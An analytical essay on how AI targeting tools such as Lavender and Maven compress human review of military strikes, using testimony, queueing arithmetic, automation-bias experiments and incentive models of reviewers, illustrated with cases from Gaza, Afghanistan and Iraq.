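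These people describe pressure to produce targets, though none describes a written daily quota. Their accounts come from several units and reached the public through different journalists, which makes the demand for numbers one of the better-supported parts of the Gaza evidence.

### How a sample replaced the individual check

In earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" for a senior operative whom it was willing to kill at home, even with family present. Authorising each strike required a long process that staff called incrimination. An officer cross-checked the evidence that the target was senior in Hamas's military wing, found their address and contact details, and established when they were at home. Staff could manage this for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, whatever their rank, and the list grew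 to tens of thousands.

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to find out why the software had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. The magazine's sources said they had, in effect, to treat a marking as an order.

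A 90 percent result means that about one in ten marked people was not affiliated with Hamas. At that rate, 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. This estimate is rough even if the checkers made no mistakes. If they examined 300 people, sampling error would put the true share of wrong markings between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The true number is probably higher for other reasons too. The sample could represent only people above the cut-off in use at the time, so it probably understated the errors among people added when officers later lowered the cut-off. "Affiliated with Hamas" is also a looser standard than membership of its military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues more generally that the Israeli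 tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The officers knew about the errors. One source said the army treated mistakes statistically, so an officer who was unsure about a particular person could still go ahead because the list as a whole was good enough. In effect, the command was approving the list rather than each person on it. A reviewer who followed this rule had no reason to open a file, because its contents would not change the outcome.

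Sampling is a reasonable way to decide whether a tool is useful, but each of Lavender's errors was a person whom the army would bomb at home, usually with relatives. A factory can test a few hundred bolts from a batch and ship the rest because it can price the faulty ones and replace them. B. defended the method and claimed to trust a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That comparison has some force in the weeks after a massacre, but it supports using Lavender alongside a careful reviewer, and the army used Lavender instead of one.

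The Washington Post's sources said the army also cut other checks. Before the war, a prediction from Lavender needed support from two pieces of intelligence from human sources. The army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person thought halving the intelligence work was acceptable because the army was at war, but objected that the army "sometimes cut all the work."

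Speed also came at the expense of accuracy in estimates of civilian harm. The soldier's unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza and received a simple formula. The formula used the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25 percent or less, the system showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The formula missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead. The soldier thought calling residents would have been more accurate but taken far longer.

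### Twenty seconds and what they covered

"I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," B. also told +972 Magazine, describing dozens of such reviews every day. The reviewer used the 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman on the list meant that the software had probably made a mistake. If the officer heard a male voice, that was enough for permission to bomb, subject to an examination of the expected collateral damage.

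This check would catch one kind of error, a militant's phone that now belonged to his wife. It would miss a phone he had given to his son, an older brother or a stranger, and B. said such cases made up most of Lavender's mistakes. It would also miss the error when Lavender flagged a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name and nickname. The earlier test for nominal approval was the share of wrong proposals that reviewers caught, and for men that share was close to zero. B. claimed to have added no value as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval."

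A shortage of time seems unlikely to explain why the reviews took only 20 seconds. Sixty such reviews take 20 minutes, so if B. did sixty in an eight-hour shift, seven hours and 40 minutes remained. Spending five minutes on each would have taken five hours. The words "at this stage" matter, because the same officers may have spent much of the day on other steps, such as estimating how many civilians were in a house. But those steps would have had to fill the rest of the shift to leave only 20 minutes for deciding whether they had the right person.

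A rough calculation for the whole operation gives a similar answer. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If each worked eight hours, they worked 2,400 hours a day in total. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 people would have taken about 6,200 hours, or just over two and a half days of the centre's time. Spending five hours on each, the longest vetting time that the Post's sources mention, would have taken 185,000 hours, or 77 days. These soldiers had other work and may not have been the people who reviewed Lavender's lists, so the results are useful only as orders of magnitude. The army could not have given everyone on the list the longest review while bombing at that pace, but it probably had time to spend minutes on each person instead of seconds.

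The testimony suggests that commanders decided how much scrutiny each file should get. One source who defended the system said that a senior commander merited an officer's time, but that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it." B. recalled that staff at first checked the machine for errors, but stopped once they came to rely on it. According to the Post, an individual analyst could click through to the intelligence behind a prediction, but senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish an algorithm's finding from a human source's.

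Haste still mattered, but mainly in decisions made above the reviewer. The army had chosen to pursue tens of thousands of people at once, and it kept the review short to avoid delaying strikes, so 20 seconds became the standard. A more conscientious officer could have taken longer, but according to these sources had no instruction to do so and would have been working against commanders who were demanding more names.

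### The military's replies

The IDF rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that its systems are auxiliary tools that help officers, and that an analyst must independently examine every target and verify that it is legitimate under IDF directives and international law. It also said it assesses the military advantage and expected collateral damage of each strike individually. In its reply to the *Guardian*, published on the IDF website, it added that it attacks only military targets and military operatives, and accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields.

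The IDF went further on Lavender itself, saying in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024) that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The colonel described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The colonel also stressed that people make the final decision. UPI (2024) reported that a few days after the denial, the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about targets.

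The IDF's account conflicts with the testimony only in part. Elliott finds the IDF's description of Lavender as simply a database partly compatible with the testimony, since analysts can treat even a database's output as already validated. A rule that requires an independent examination is also compatible with examinations that last 20 seconds. The two sides do conflict over the rule itself. The IDF says its directives required an independent check in every case, while the magazine's sources say that from about the third week the army told them they could skip it. Either one side is wrong about the orders, or different units had different orders.

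The IDF told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation, that the ability to compile information makes targeting more accurate, and that if anything the tools had reduced collateral damage. That could be true of a given strike, since a more precise location for a rocket pit makes it easier to spare the house next door. But this defence does not address the complaint that the tools allowed the army to attack far more homes than it could have found before.

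### How well other reporting supports the testimony

The testimony has spread widely, which makes it look better supported than it is. In the 2024 investigation, the 20-second figure appears to come from B. alone. Weeks later, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed it to "intelligence officers" in the plural, and many others have since repeated it. The *Guardian* published its own article on the same day as the investigation, but *Fortune* (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the paper, so the article is not independent confirmation. *Fortune* also says that the sources are unnamed and that it could not verify their claims.

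The Washington Post provides better corroboration. Its reporters spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, and one of them said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. A second news organisation has therefore reported the same kind of check, although outsiders cannot rule out that the two share a source. The Post's reporting does not corroborate how long the check took, since the shortest review it mentions lasted three minutes, nine times as long as B.'s. Practice may have varied between units and weeks, or B. may have been timing one step and the Post's sources the whole review.

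*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. According to a Reuters summary in Dawn, the military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk. The *Times* interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select or vet targets. Country News reports that the military acknowledged changing the rules but insisted they remained lawful. An order about acceptable civilian deaths is different from a standard for deciding whether a target is a militant. But the order was in force about two weeks before the army adopted Lavender's lists wholesale, so the loosening of the rules cannot have begun with the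 software, which favours permissive policy as an explanation.

The Lavender testimony is less clear about timing. Sources said blanket approval came about two weeks into the war. Yet a source called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, and that the army then stopped it mainly to save bombs. Another source remembered the list expanding a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza, to include everyone Lavender had marked. The army relied on the sample for a few days at most if E. is right, but for several weeks, with many more people at risk, if the other source is. According to the same investigation, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk by April 2024, partly because of American pressure.

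*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that no one can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems. Approval times, the cut-off in force each day and the number of refusals would settle most of the dispute. The IDF may already have this data if the software kept a log.

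## How much checking a given tempo allows

Even without such logs, an outsider can calculate the maximum average review time per target from the number of reviewers a command has and the number of targets it handles. Reviewers may take less time than that, as those who spent 20 seconds on a file in Gaza apparently did.

### Minutes per target

The average time available to check each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each one works, divided by the number of targets. Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day have 12,000 minutes together. If the rules require three separate checks (of the intelligence, the law and the expected civilian harm, for example), the time for each target has to cover all three.

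| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Minutes per check, with three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 240 | 80 |
| 200 | 60 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

These figures overstate the time available for each target, because they leave no time for meals, briefings or handing over to the next shift. If these take a third of the day, the 4 minutes in the third row shrink to 2 minutes 40 seconds. The last row uses the daily capacity that Katrina Manson reported for Maven with language models. A real command would have more than 20 reviewers, but it would need 2,000 to give each of 5,000 targets the 240 minutes in the first row.

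Reviewers would have spent part of those 240 minutes gathering data rather than judging it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven programme. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software, staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that ratio, a 240-minute review contains about 7 minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, a 12-minute review could contain more analysis than that.

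This is a good argument that a faster process can check just as well, but it depends on a round figure from the programme's founder. It also depends on gathering information and checking it being separate work, which they often aren't. For example, an analyst who has to ring another office for recent imagery of a warehouse may learn during the call that the building is now a clinic.

### What a queue adds

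The averages above assume that files arrive evenly through the day. In practice they come in bursts, and a file that arrives during a burst has to wait.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, files that arrive at random, and reviews that vary in length around an average. Let *S* be the average review time and *u* the utilisation, which is the share of the reviewer's working time that the incoming files take up. The average time from a file's arrival to its decision is then *S* / (1 − *u*). If reviews average 10 minutes, that time is 20 minutes at 50 percent utilisation, 100 minutes at 90 percent and 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, at 99 percent. On average, the file spends all but 10 minutes of those 17 hours waiting.

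The time rises so steeply because a reviewer with little slack can't clear one burst of files before the next arrives. Raising the load from 90 to 99 percent adds only 10 percent more files, but the average file then takes ten times as long to clear.

These are long-run averages, so a cell that has one frantic day followed by a quiet one will never build up a 17-hour queue. Sharing the work also greatly reduces delays. If any of 20 reviewers can take any file from a single queue, the average time is about 13 minutes at 90 percent load and 57 minutes at 99 percent. But if every file needs the one lawyer on shift, or the one officer with authority to approve it, the files queue for that person however many analysts the cell employs.

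### Three ways to shorten the queue

Suppose each of the 20 reviewers has a separate queue, the average review takes 10 minutes, and the command sends 1,188 files a day. Reviewers are then busy 99 percent of their working time. The cell can cut the average time from arrival to decision to about 20 minutes in any of three ways.

| Way out | Change needed | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | From 20 reviewers to 40 | A headquarters that can find, clear and train them |
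| Fewer targets | From 1,188 a day to 600 | The commander |
| Shorter reviews | From 10 minutes to 6.7 | Nobody |

Shortening the review by a third has the same effect on the queue as doubling the staff, because each file takes less time and holds up other files less. A reviewer can do it alone and immediately, and the signature will look the same. A supervisor who can see the length of the queue but not the care taken over each file will probably think the cell has improved. The cell's capacity also rises from 1,200 files a day to almost 1,800, so a commander who wants more targets may send more files.

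Few rules prevent rushed checks, since Article 57 sets no minimum time for them and the Pentagon's autonomy directive does not cover software that recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that recommendations from such software are hard to verify independently when time is short.

A commander is always legally free to choose fewer targets. As Shereshevsky (2026) stresses in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. With the legal scholar Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that forces used to hold back partly because they could not find or strike everything the law allowed, and that software is removing this limit. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not an empirical finding, and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the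 software.

### Planned targets and late additions

Dividing a day's reviewing time by that day's strikes does not reliably show how long anyone spent on each target's file, because a force may have prepared many of the targets months earlier. This applies to the opening day of the Iran war, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets.

Suppose a command strikes 1,000 targets on the first day of a war. Its 20 reviewers, working 10-hour days, prepared 800 of them over the previous 100 days, which allowed 25 hours for each. The other 200 arrive that morning and can get an hour each if the reviewers do nothing else. If the reviewers also spend 10 minutes on each of the 800 older files to confirm that it is still correct, they have 20 minutes left for each new target. Dividing the day's 12,000 minutes of reviewer time by 1,000 strikes gives an average of 12 minutes, which doesn't match the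 time spent on a target in either group.

The share of late additions is likely to grow as a war goes on, because the force uses up the targets it prepared in peacetime. The time reviewers spend on each file can therefore fall steeply even when the number of strikes per day stays constant.

Air planning provides some protection against mistakes because it is slow. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that the US joint air tasking cycle, which matches aircraft and crews to targets, needs 72 hours of lead time. Somebody might notice a mistake during those three days if the target enters at the start. The paper proposes using AI to shorten the cycle considerably, so that aircraft can respond sooner to new needs. Unless the command protected the time for review, a shorter cycle would leave planned targets with little more time than late additions get.

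### When speed becomes the aim

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers and software companies rehearsed finding targets, choosing among them and firing at practice ones. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

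If a staff one hundredth the size produces the same number of targets, it has one hundredth of the human time for each. Cukor's percentages explain only part of that reduction. If the 2003 staff spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, they did the analytical work of 60 full-time people, three times as many as the corps had. The comparison is also between exercises and a war, and it measures efficiency rather than the share of targets that were wrong.

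Army leaders hoped that units would make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions in an hour. At that rate, a 20-person cell with one person on each decision would have 72 seconds for each. Decisions to dismiss a target count toward the total as much as decisions to choose one. That removes one fault of a target quota, but a reviewer would still have little time to find grounds for refusing.

Michael Kurilla, the general who championed the project, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became, not by whether developers met software milestones. Probasco says this gave the developers freedom to change course. Kurilla was assessing the software project rather than individual reviewers, but his approach made speed part of how the Army defined success from early on.

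In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, assuming the 20,000 reported in May 2025 kept doubling every six months, as Palantir says they had been. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told Manson that the fivefold gain from language models comes on top of a tenfold gain from software that recognises objects in images. If the two gains multiply, a staff of the same size that used all the extra speed to process more targets would go from 240 minutes per target to less than 5. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That is possible if a command uses some of the time saved for checking, but a command that wants as many targets as possible has a reason not to.

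US special operations forces in Iraq pursued speed before any of this software existed. *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz 2018) reports that a task force under General Stanley McChrystal increased its raids from 18 in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006, then kept up about 300 a month into 2009. William McRaven, McChrystal's deputy and later successor, said the force had to "capture or kill on an industrial scale". Another of its generals, Bennett Sacolick, said it intended to raid faster than al-Qaeda in Iraq could withstand.

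The task force reached this pace partly by bringing in people from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies. It also let lower ranks make decisions that had previously waited for senior leaders. Many of its targets were late additions. In a passage that the blog Isegoria quotes, McChrystal recalled that the force could carry out three raids in a row in one night, the second and third against people it had not known about when the night began.

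A raid allows a check that a bombing does not, because soldiers at the door can see who is in the house. They can also release a prisoner they took by mistake, though not someone they shot. The Iraq figures show how far a determined command can raise its tempo, but they are therefore a poor guide to how many errors would occur in an air campaign at the same pace.

### What hurry does to people using automated aids

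The calculations so far give only the time available and don't measure how people use it. Several experiments have put people under time pressure while a machine advised them, with mixed results.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found the clearest effect. They asked 316 people to prescribe medicines to fictional aliens by working through logical rules, with recommendations from a program. Most of the recommendations were for the best medicine, but about 20 percent were correct but inferior and another 20 percent were wrong. Only some participants saw a timer, which suggested 60 seconds per alien. Among those who saw the recommendation before answering, the timer cut the average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41, and people followed wrong or inferior recommendations 59 percent of the time, up from 41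 percent without the timer.

Participants who received advice saw their overall score fall only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1, because the advice was usually good. Those who worked without it fell from 0.66 to 0.51. People caught a smaller share of the software's errors when rushed, but a command that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this and conclude that the software had protected its staff from the effects of haste.

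In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute blocks with and without the timer. People who had worked against the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. The timer did not significantly increase reliance on bad advice, perhaps because people kept hurrying in the untimed blocks. If reviewers of military targets behave the same way, a command that relaxes its tempo may not restore careful review immediately.

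Time pressure had a smaller effect on professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with software. A 10-second countdown ran for half the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the software) to 1 (adopting its figure), average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In 7 percent of cases the software's error led someone to abandon a correct judgement, and the countdown did not change that rate. The errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, but each average rests on only 19 cases.

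Checking whether two photographs show the same person is closer to what some targeting staff do. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again. They changed their answers on 17.7 percent of the 2-second pairs and 14.8 percent of the 10-second ones. Time pressure did not significantly increase how many of the system's errors they accepted, but the system made only two errors at each speed, too few to rule out an effect. Even with 10 seconds, people often gave up a correct answer when the system's answer differed.

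*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that people relied more on an automated aid when they were short of time. The aid was right 85 percent of the time and the participants were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to rely on it.

These experiments make it likely that hurry increases reliance on a machine that people believe outperforms them, though their estimates of how many extra errors get through differ. The experiments probably understate the effect in a targeting cell. Rosbach and colleagues note that in hospitals, real time pressure usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. Participants in the alien experiment also had no commander waiting for their next decision. Effort may matter apart from time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data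 with an AI system's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work.

The best evidence from soldiers is less worrying. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information eliminated this difference. If soldiers start out wary of the machine, commanders can't assume that nominal approval is simply human nature. But reading the detailed information takes time, and a reviewer with 72 seconds may not get to it.

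### The military case for speed

A missile launcher may be in the open for only a few minutes. In the one-reviewer queue above, with 10-minute reviews, if launchers stay in view for 15 minutes, the reviewer decides in time on about 53 percent of them at half load and only 14 percent at 90 percent load. Launchers that escape can still fire, so delay can also cause casualties.

McChrystal made the same argument about networks of people. The 18 raids of August 2004 went well but "couldn't make a dent" in the insurgency, because al-Qaeda in Iraq replaced its losses faster than the task force inflicted them. After several years at the higher rate, weekly attacks fell from nearly 1,800 in the summer of 2007 to fewer than 200 at the end of 2009, and annual American military deaths fell from 904 to 149. Shultz also credits a new counterinsurgency strategy, 30,000 extra troops and the Sunni tribes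 that turned against al-Qaeda. Violence kept rising for months after the task force reached 300 raids a month, so the raids can't have been enough by themselves. But the commanders had good reason to think 18 a month was too few.

In the Iran war, US officers described speed as a way to disable enemy forces before they could recover. The Arms Control Association quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, as saying that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Slow review does not guarantee accuracy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the Belgrade embassy bombing and the 2015 American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, among the mistakes that large staffs and rigorous procedures did not prevent.

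These arguments are strongest for targets that move or are about to attack, and a cell can review those quickly without rushing the rest. If launchers are rare and the reviewer drops other work whenever one appears, the chance of a decision within 15 minutes rises to 78 percent, however long the ordinary queue is. The other files wait a little longer, but nobody has to shorten their reviews. A warehouse that has stood in the same place for 20 years will usually still be there after a two-hour check. If the enemy is about to move the missiles inside, the strike may be urgent, but the commander can put that file ahead of the others and leave the rest of the list at its normal pace.

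## What it costs a reviewer to say no

Even a reviewer with plenty of time runs a greater personal risk by wrongly delaying a strike than by wrongly approving one. If the reviewer holds up a strike on an enemy commander who then escapes, everyone waiting for the decision knows who delayed it. A reviewer who approves a family's home as a command post shares the responsibility with the analyst who built the file, the lawyer who read it and the officer who gave the order. The command may never investigate the strike, so it may never learn that the target was wrong.

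### Two costs and a threshold

A simple model shows how these risks can move the approval threshold. Let *p* be the chance that the target is valid, as the reviewer judges it. Let *d* be the reviewer's personal cost for refusing or delaying a valid target (not, as earlier, the share of errors caught), and *c* the expected personal cost of approving a wrong one. Approving then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *d*. A reviewer who cares only about personal cost approves when

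*p* > *c* / (*c* + *d*)

If *c* is 9 and *d* is 1, the threshold is 0.90. If *c* is 1 and *d* is 4, the threshold falls to 0.20, and the reviewer will approve a target they think is probably a mistake.

The expected cost *c* is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Suppose the punishment for a wrong approval is a penalty of 100 units but follows only one wrong approval in 100, while an angry call from a superior is a penalty of 5 units and follows four refusals in five. Then *c* is 1 and *d* is 4. The punishment is 20 times as severe as the call, but the threshold is still 0.20 because wrong approvals are so rarely punished.

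The formula assumes that a reviewer is not penalized for refusing a target that turns out to be wrong. But a superior who wanted the strike may never find out whether a refused target was valid, and may be equally annoyed by every refusal. If every refusal is penalized equally, the reviewer approves whenever *p* exceeds 1 − *d*/*c*.

| Cost of a wrong approval (*c*) | Cost of a refusal (*d*) | Threshold if superiors penalise only refusals of valid targets | Threshold if superiors penalise every refusal |
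|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | None: the reviewer approves everything |

In the bottom right cell, approval is nominal even though the reviewer does not trust the software at all. Automation bias would instead inflate *p* without changing the threshold.

### When a check is worth the time

A reviewer who is inclined to approve could first check the file. If the target is wrong, the check has a chance *q* of exposing the error. The check is therefore worth (1 − *p*) × *q* × *c* to the reviewer, who benefits overall only if that exceeds the loss from the time spent.

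If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is one half, the check is worth 0.225 units when *c* is 9 and 0.025 when *c* is 1. A reviewer who values the time a check takes at 0.1 units will check in the first case but not the second. A faster tempo raises the value of that time, and so does a superior who complains about every delay.

Better software also weakens the reviewer's incentive to check. If the list improves until *p* is 0.99, the check is worth only 0.045 units even when *c* is 9, and the reviewer stops checking. Out of 1,000 proposals, 10 wrong ones now get through, which is still fewer than the 25 that got through when 50 were wrong and the reviewer caught half. But if the list later gets worse and the reviewer doesn't notice, the additional wrong proposals will also get through unchecked.

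### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is conscience. Cox, the former military lawyer who described stopping mistaken strikes, presumably wasn't trying to avoid a reprimand. If a reviewer dreads killing the wrong people as much as 35 units of damage to their career, *c* rises from 1 to 36 and, with *d* at 4, the threshold returns to 0.90.

Conscience can also push a reviewer towards approval. A reviewer who believes that a van is carrying a bomb towards friendly troops will dread letting it through, which adds to *d*. Professional duty is less flexible, since Article 57 requires feasible verification regardless of the effect on the reviewer's career. The model leaves out the option of asking for more information and assumes that reviewers can judge *p* well. Armed forces do not publish figures from which anyone could estimate *c* or *d*, so real cases can show which way these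 push reviewers but not how strongly.

### The target who got away

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the American war in Afghanistan, a CIA Predator drone followed a convoy into Kandahar. Intelligence officers believed the convoy was carrying Mullah Mohammed Omar, the Taliban's leader. General Tommy Franks, the head of US Central Command, was watching the video in Florida and had kept the decision to strike for himself.

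According to Lambeth's *Air Power Against Terror* (2005), a RAND history of the campaign, Franks was inclined to approve the strike but held back after his military lawyer suggested that the convoy might be a ruse to provoke civilian deaths and pointed to the rules of engagement and the danger to bystanders. Franks's headquarters called the Pentagon, where Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the strike immediately, but by then the man they took for Omar had disappeared. The drone fired anyway, destroying a vehicle and killing several bodyguards, as Woods (2015) recounts in *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*.

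Rumsfeld was reportedly furious. Dawn's *US missed chance to kill Omar* (2001) quotes the journalist Seymour Hersh describing him as "kicking a lot of glass and breaking doors". According to VOA, Rumsfeld declined to respond directly when reporters asked about Hersh's article. Thirteen years later, David Deptula, who had helped run the air war that night, was still angry and told Woods that it had been a major lost opportunity.

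Accounts differ on the lawyer's role. In an interview for CNN's *America Strikes Back* (2001), Hersh said that Franks was the cautious one and had told the lawyer that they should be more careful. Military Embedded Systems reports that the lawyer called the convoy a valid target and objected only after its passengers had entered a mosque. Lambeth notes that one expert watching the video saw a mosque and another saw a private house. The Intercept (2015) reports that nobody is sure who ordered the drone to fire.

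The episode fits one half of the asymmetry well, since several generals watched the target escape and within days the press was reporting who had hesitated and why. It is much weaker evidence that hesitation damages a career, because none of these accounts reports a formal penalty for Franks or the lawyer, and Franks went on to command the invasion of Iraq. Franks also had good reason to fear the opposite mistake of approving a strike that killed civilians. Whittle (2014) explains in *How We Missed Mullah Omar* that President Bush and Rumsfeld had made clear before the war that they saw civilian harm as a strategic issue, since it could turn Muslims against the United States.

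That fear seems to have raised the threshold throughout the campaign. Lambeth reports that the air operations centre had senior Taliban and al-Qaeda figures in view as many as ten times in the first six weeks without getting clearance quickly enough. Staff became "gun-shy" about proposing targets because they expected Central Command to turn them down. One Air Force officer said that when staff knew someone would examine every reported incident in detail, avoiding civilian harm became their first thought. The air commander, Charles Wald, had to remind them almost every day that they were there "because of dead Americans".

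This is the best evidence from the campaign that reviewers respond to the prospect of an investigation. It comes mostly from air commanders who resented the delays and had reason to stress how timid the process had become. Their examples also show why caution could be sensible. In one case, staff took three days to confirm that the Taliban were using a house that had belonged to Abdul Rashid Dostum, an allied warlord, and by then the Taliban had left. But Dostum had tried several times to get American aircraft to bomb his rivals, so Central Command had good reason to want a second source.

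### The dismissal of the military lawyers

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) reports that the Navy's top lawyer had already left. Hegseth told reporters the dismissals were meant to prevent "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reports that, the day before, he had told Fox News he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not try to be roadblocks to anything.

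A lawyer in a targeting cell could easily take this as a warning. The Independent reports that Pentagon veterans understood the firings as a message to obey without question. In the model, *d* is the penalty that reviewers expect, so a single well-publicised dismissal can raise it for thousands of people whom nobody has threatened.

However, no public account connects either dismissal to a delayed strike. These generals set legal priorities for their services and did not sign off on individual targets. ABC17 News reports that a week before Berger's dismissal, a right-wing social media account accused him of defying Hegseth's policy against diversity programmes, an accusation the Army denied. The Independent describes two earlier disputes in which officials told Berger to "stop meddling" or ignored him in favour of civilian lawyers.

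The effect on targeting is also unknown. Measuring it would require comparing how often lawyers objected before and after February 2025, and how many of their objections were sound. The effect may be smaller than critics feared. Maurer (2025) argues in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law* that institutional obstacles already kept lawyers in tactical units from preventing misuse of the military.

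Hegseth returned to the subject in March 2026, during the war with Iran, when he called for changing how the Pentagon divides legal work between its civilian and uniformed lawyers (Defense One, 2026). By then his department had also dismantled a programme for reducing civilian harm, whose staff had helped commanders re-examine mistaken strikes. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, had ordered such reviews and used the findings to mandate changes. Without such reviews, a command is less likely to discover a wrong approval, which lowers *c*. Critics of the programme had objected that extra oversight could make commanders hesitant, and the example of the "gun-shy" staff of 2001 makes that worry plausible.

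### What happens after a wrong strike

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone crew killed Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old aid worker, and nine members of his family in Kabul, including seven children. The crew and the cell directing it had followed Ahmadi's car for hours, believing he was an Islamic State bomber. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the city's airport.

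General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the attack a "righteous strike". Coffee or Die recounts that by mid-September investigators had found that the suspicious containers in the car held water. The building the cell had linked to the Islamic State turned out to be next door to the headquarters of Ahmadi's charity.

In December the Pentagon announced that it would change its procedures but discipline nobody. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said the process had broken down, but that there had been no negligence, misconduct or poor leadership, and that the case for personal accountability was not strong enough. According to Schifrin and Rogin of PBS NewsHour, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had accepted a recommendation from the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command. Central Command had overseen the war in Afghanistan, so its head was in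 effect advising on his own organisation's mistake.

The outcome shows how low *c* can be even when the error is public and has been investigated, and the victims have been identified. It does not show that a low *c* caused the strike. Investigators called it an honest mistake and blamed confirmation bias, according to Just Security's *Tragic Mistakes*. If that is right, the crew approved the strike because their estimate of *p* was far too high. They also had a strong moral reason to act, because a real bomber might have killed many more people at the airport.

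More evidence exists about how often the US military investigates such cases than about how often it punishes anyone. Pulitzer Center's *For a Century, the American Way of War Has Meant Killing Civilians* (2023) cites a 2020 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, which found that most civilian casualty incidents since 2001 had gone uninvestigated. When officials did investigate, they interviewed military witnesses but almost never survivors or relatives. Given those findings, fewer than half of the incidents would have led to punishment even if every investigation had. Not all of these incidents involved a wrong approval, since a strike on a valid target can also kill people nearby.

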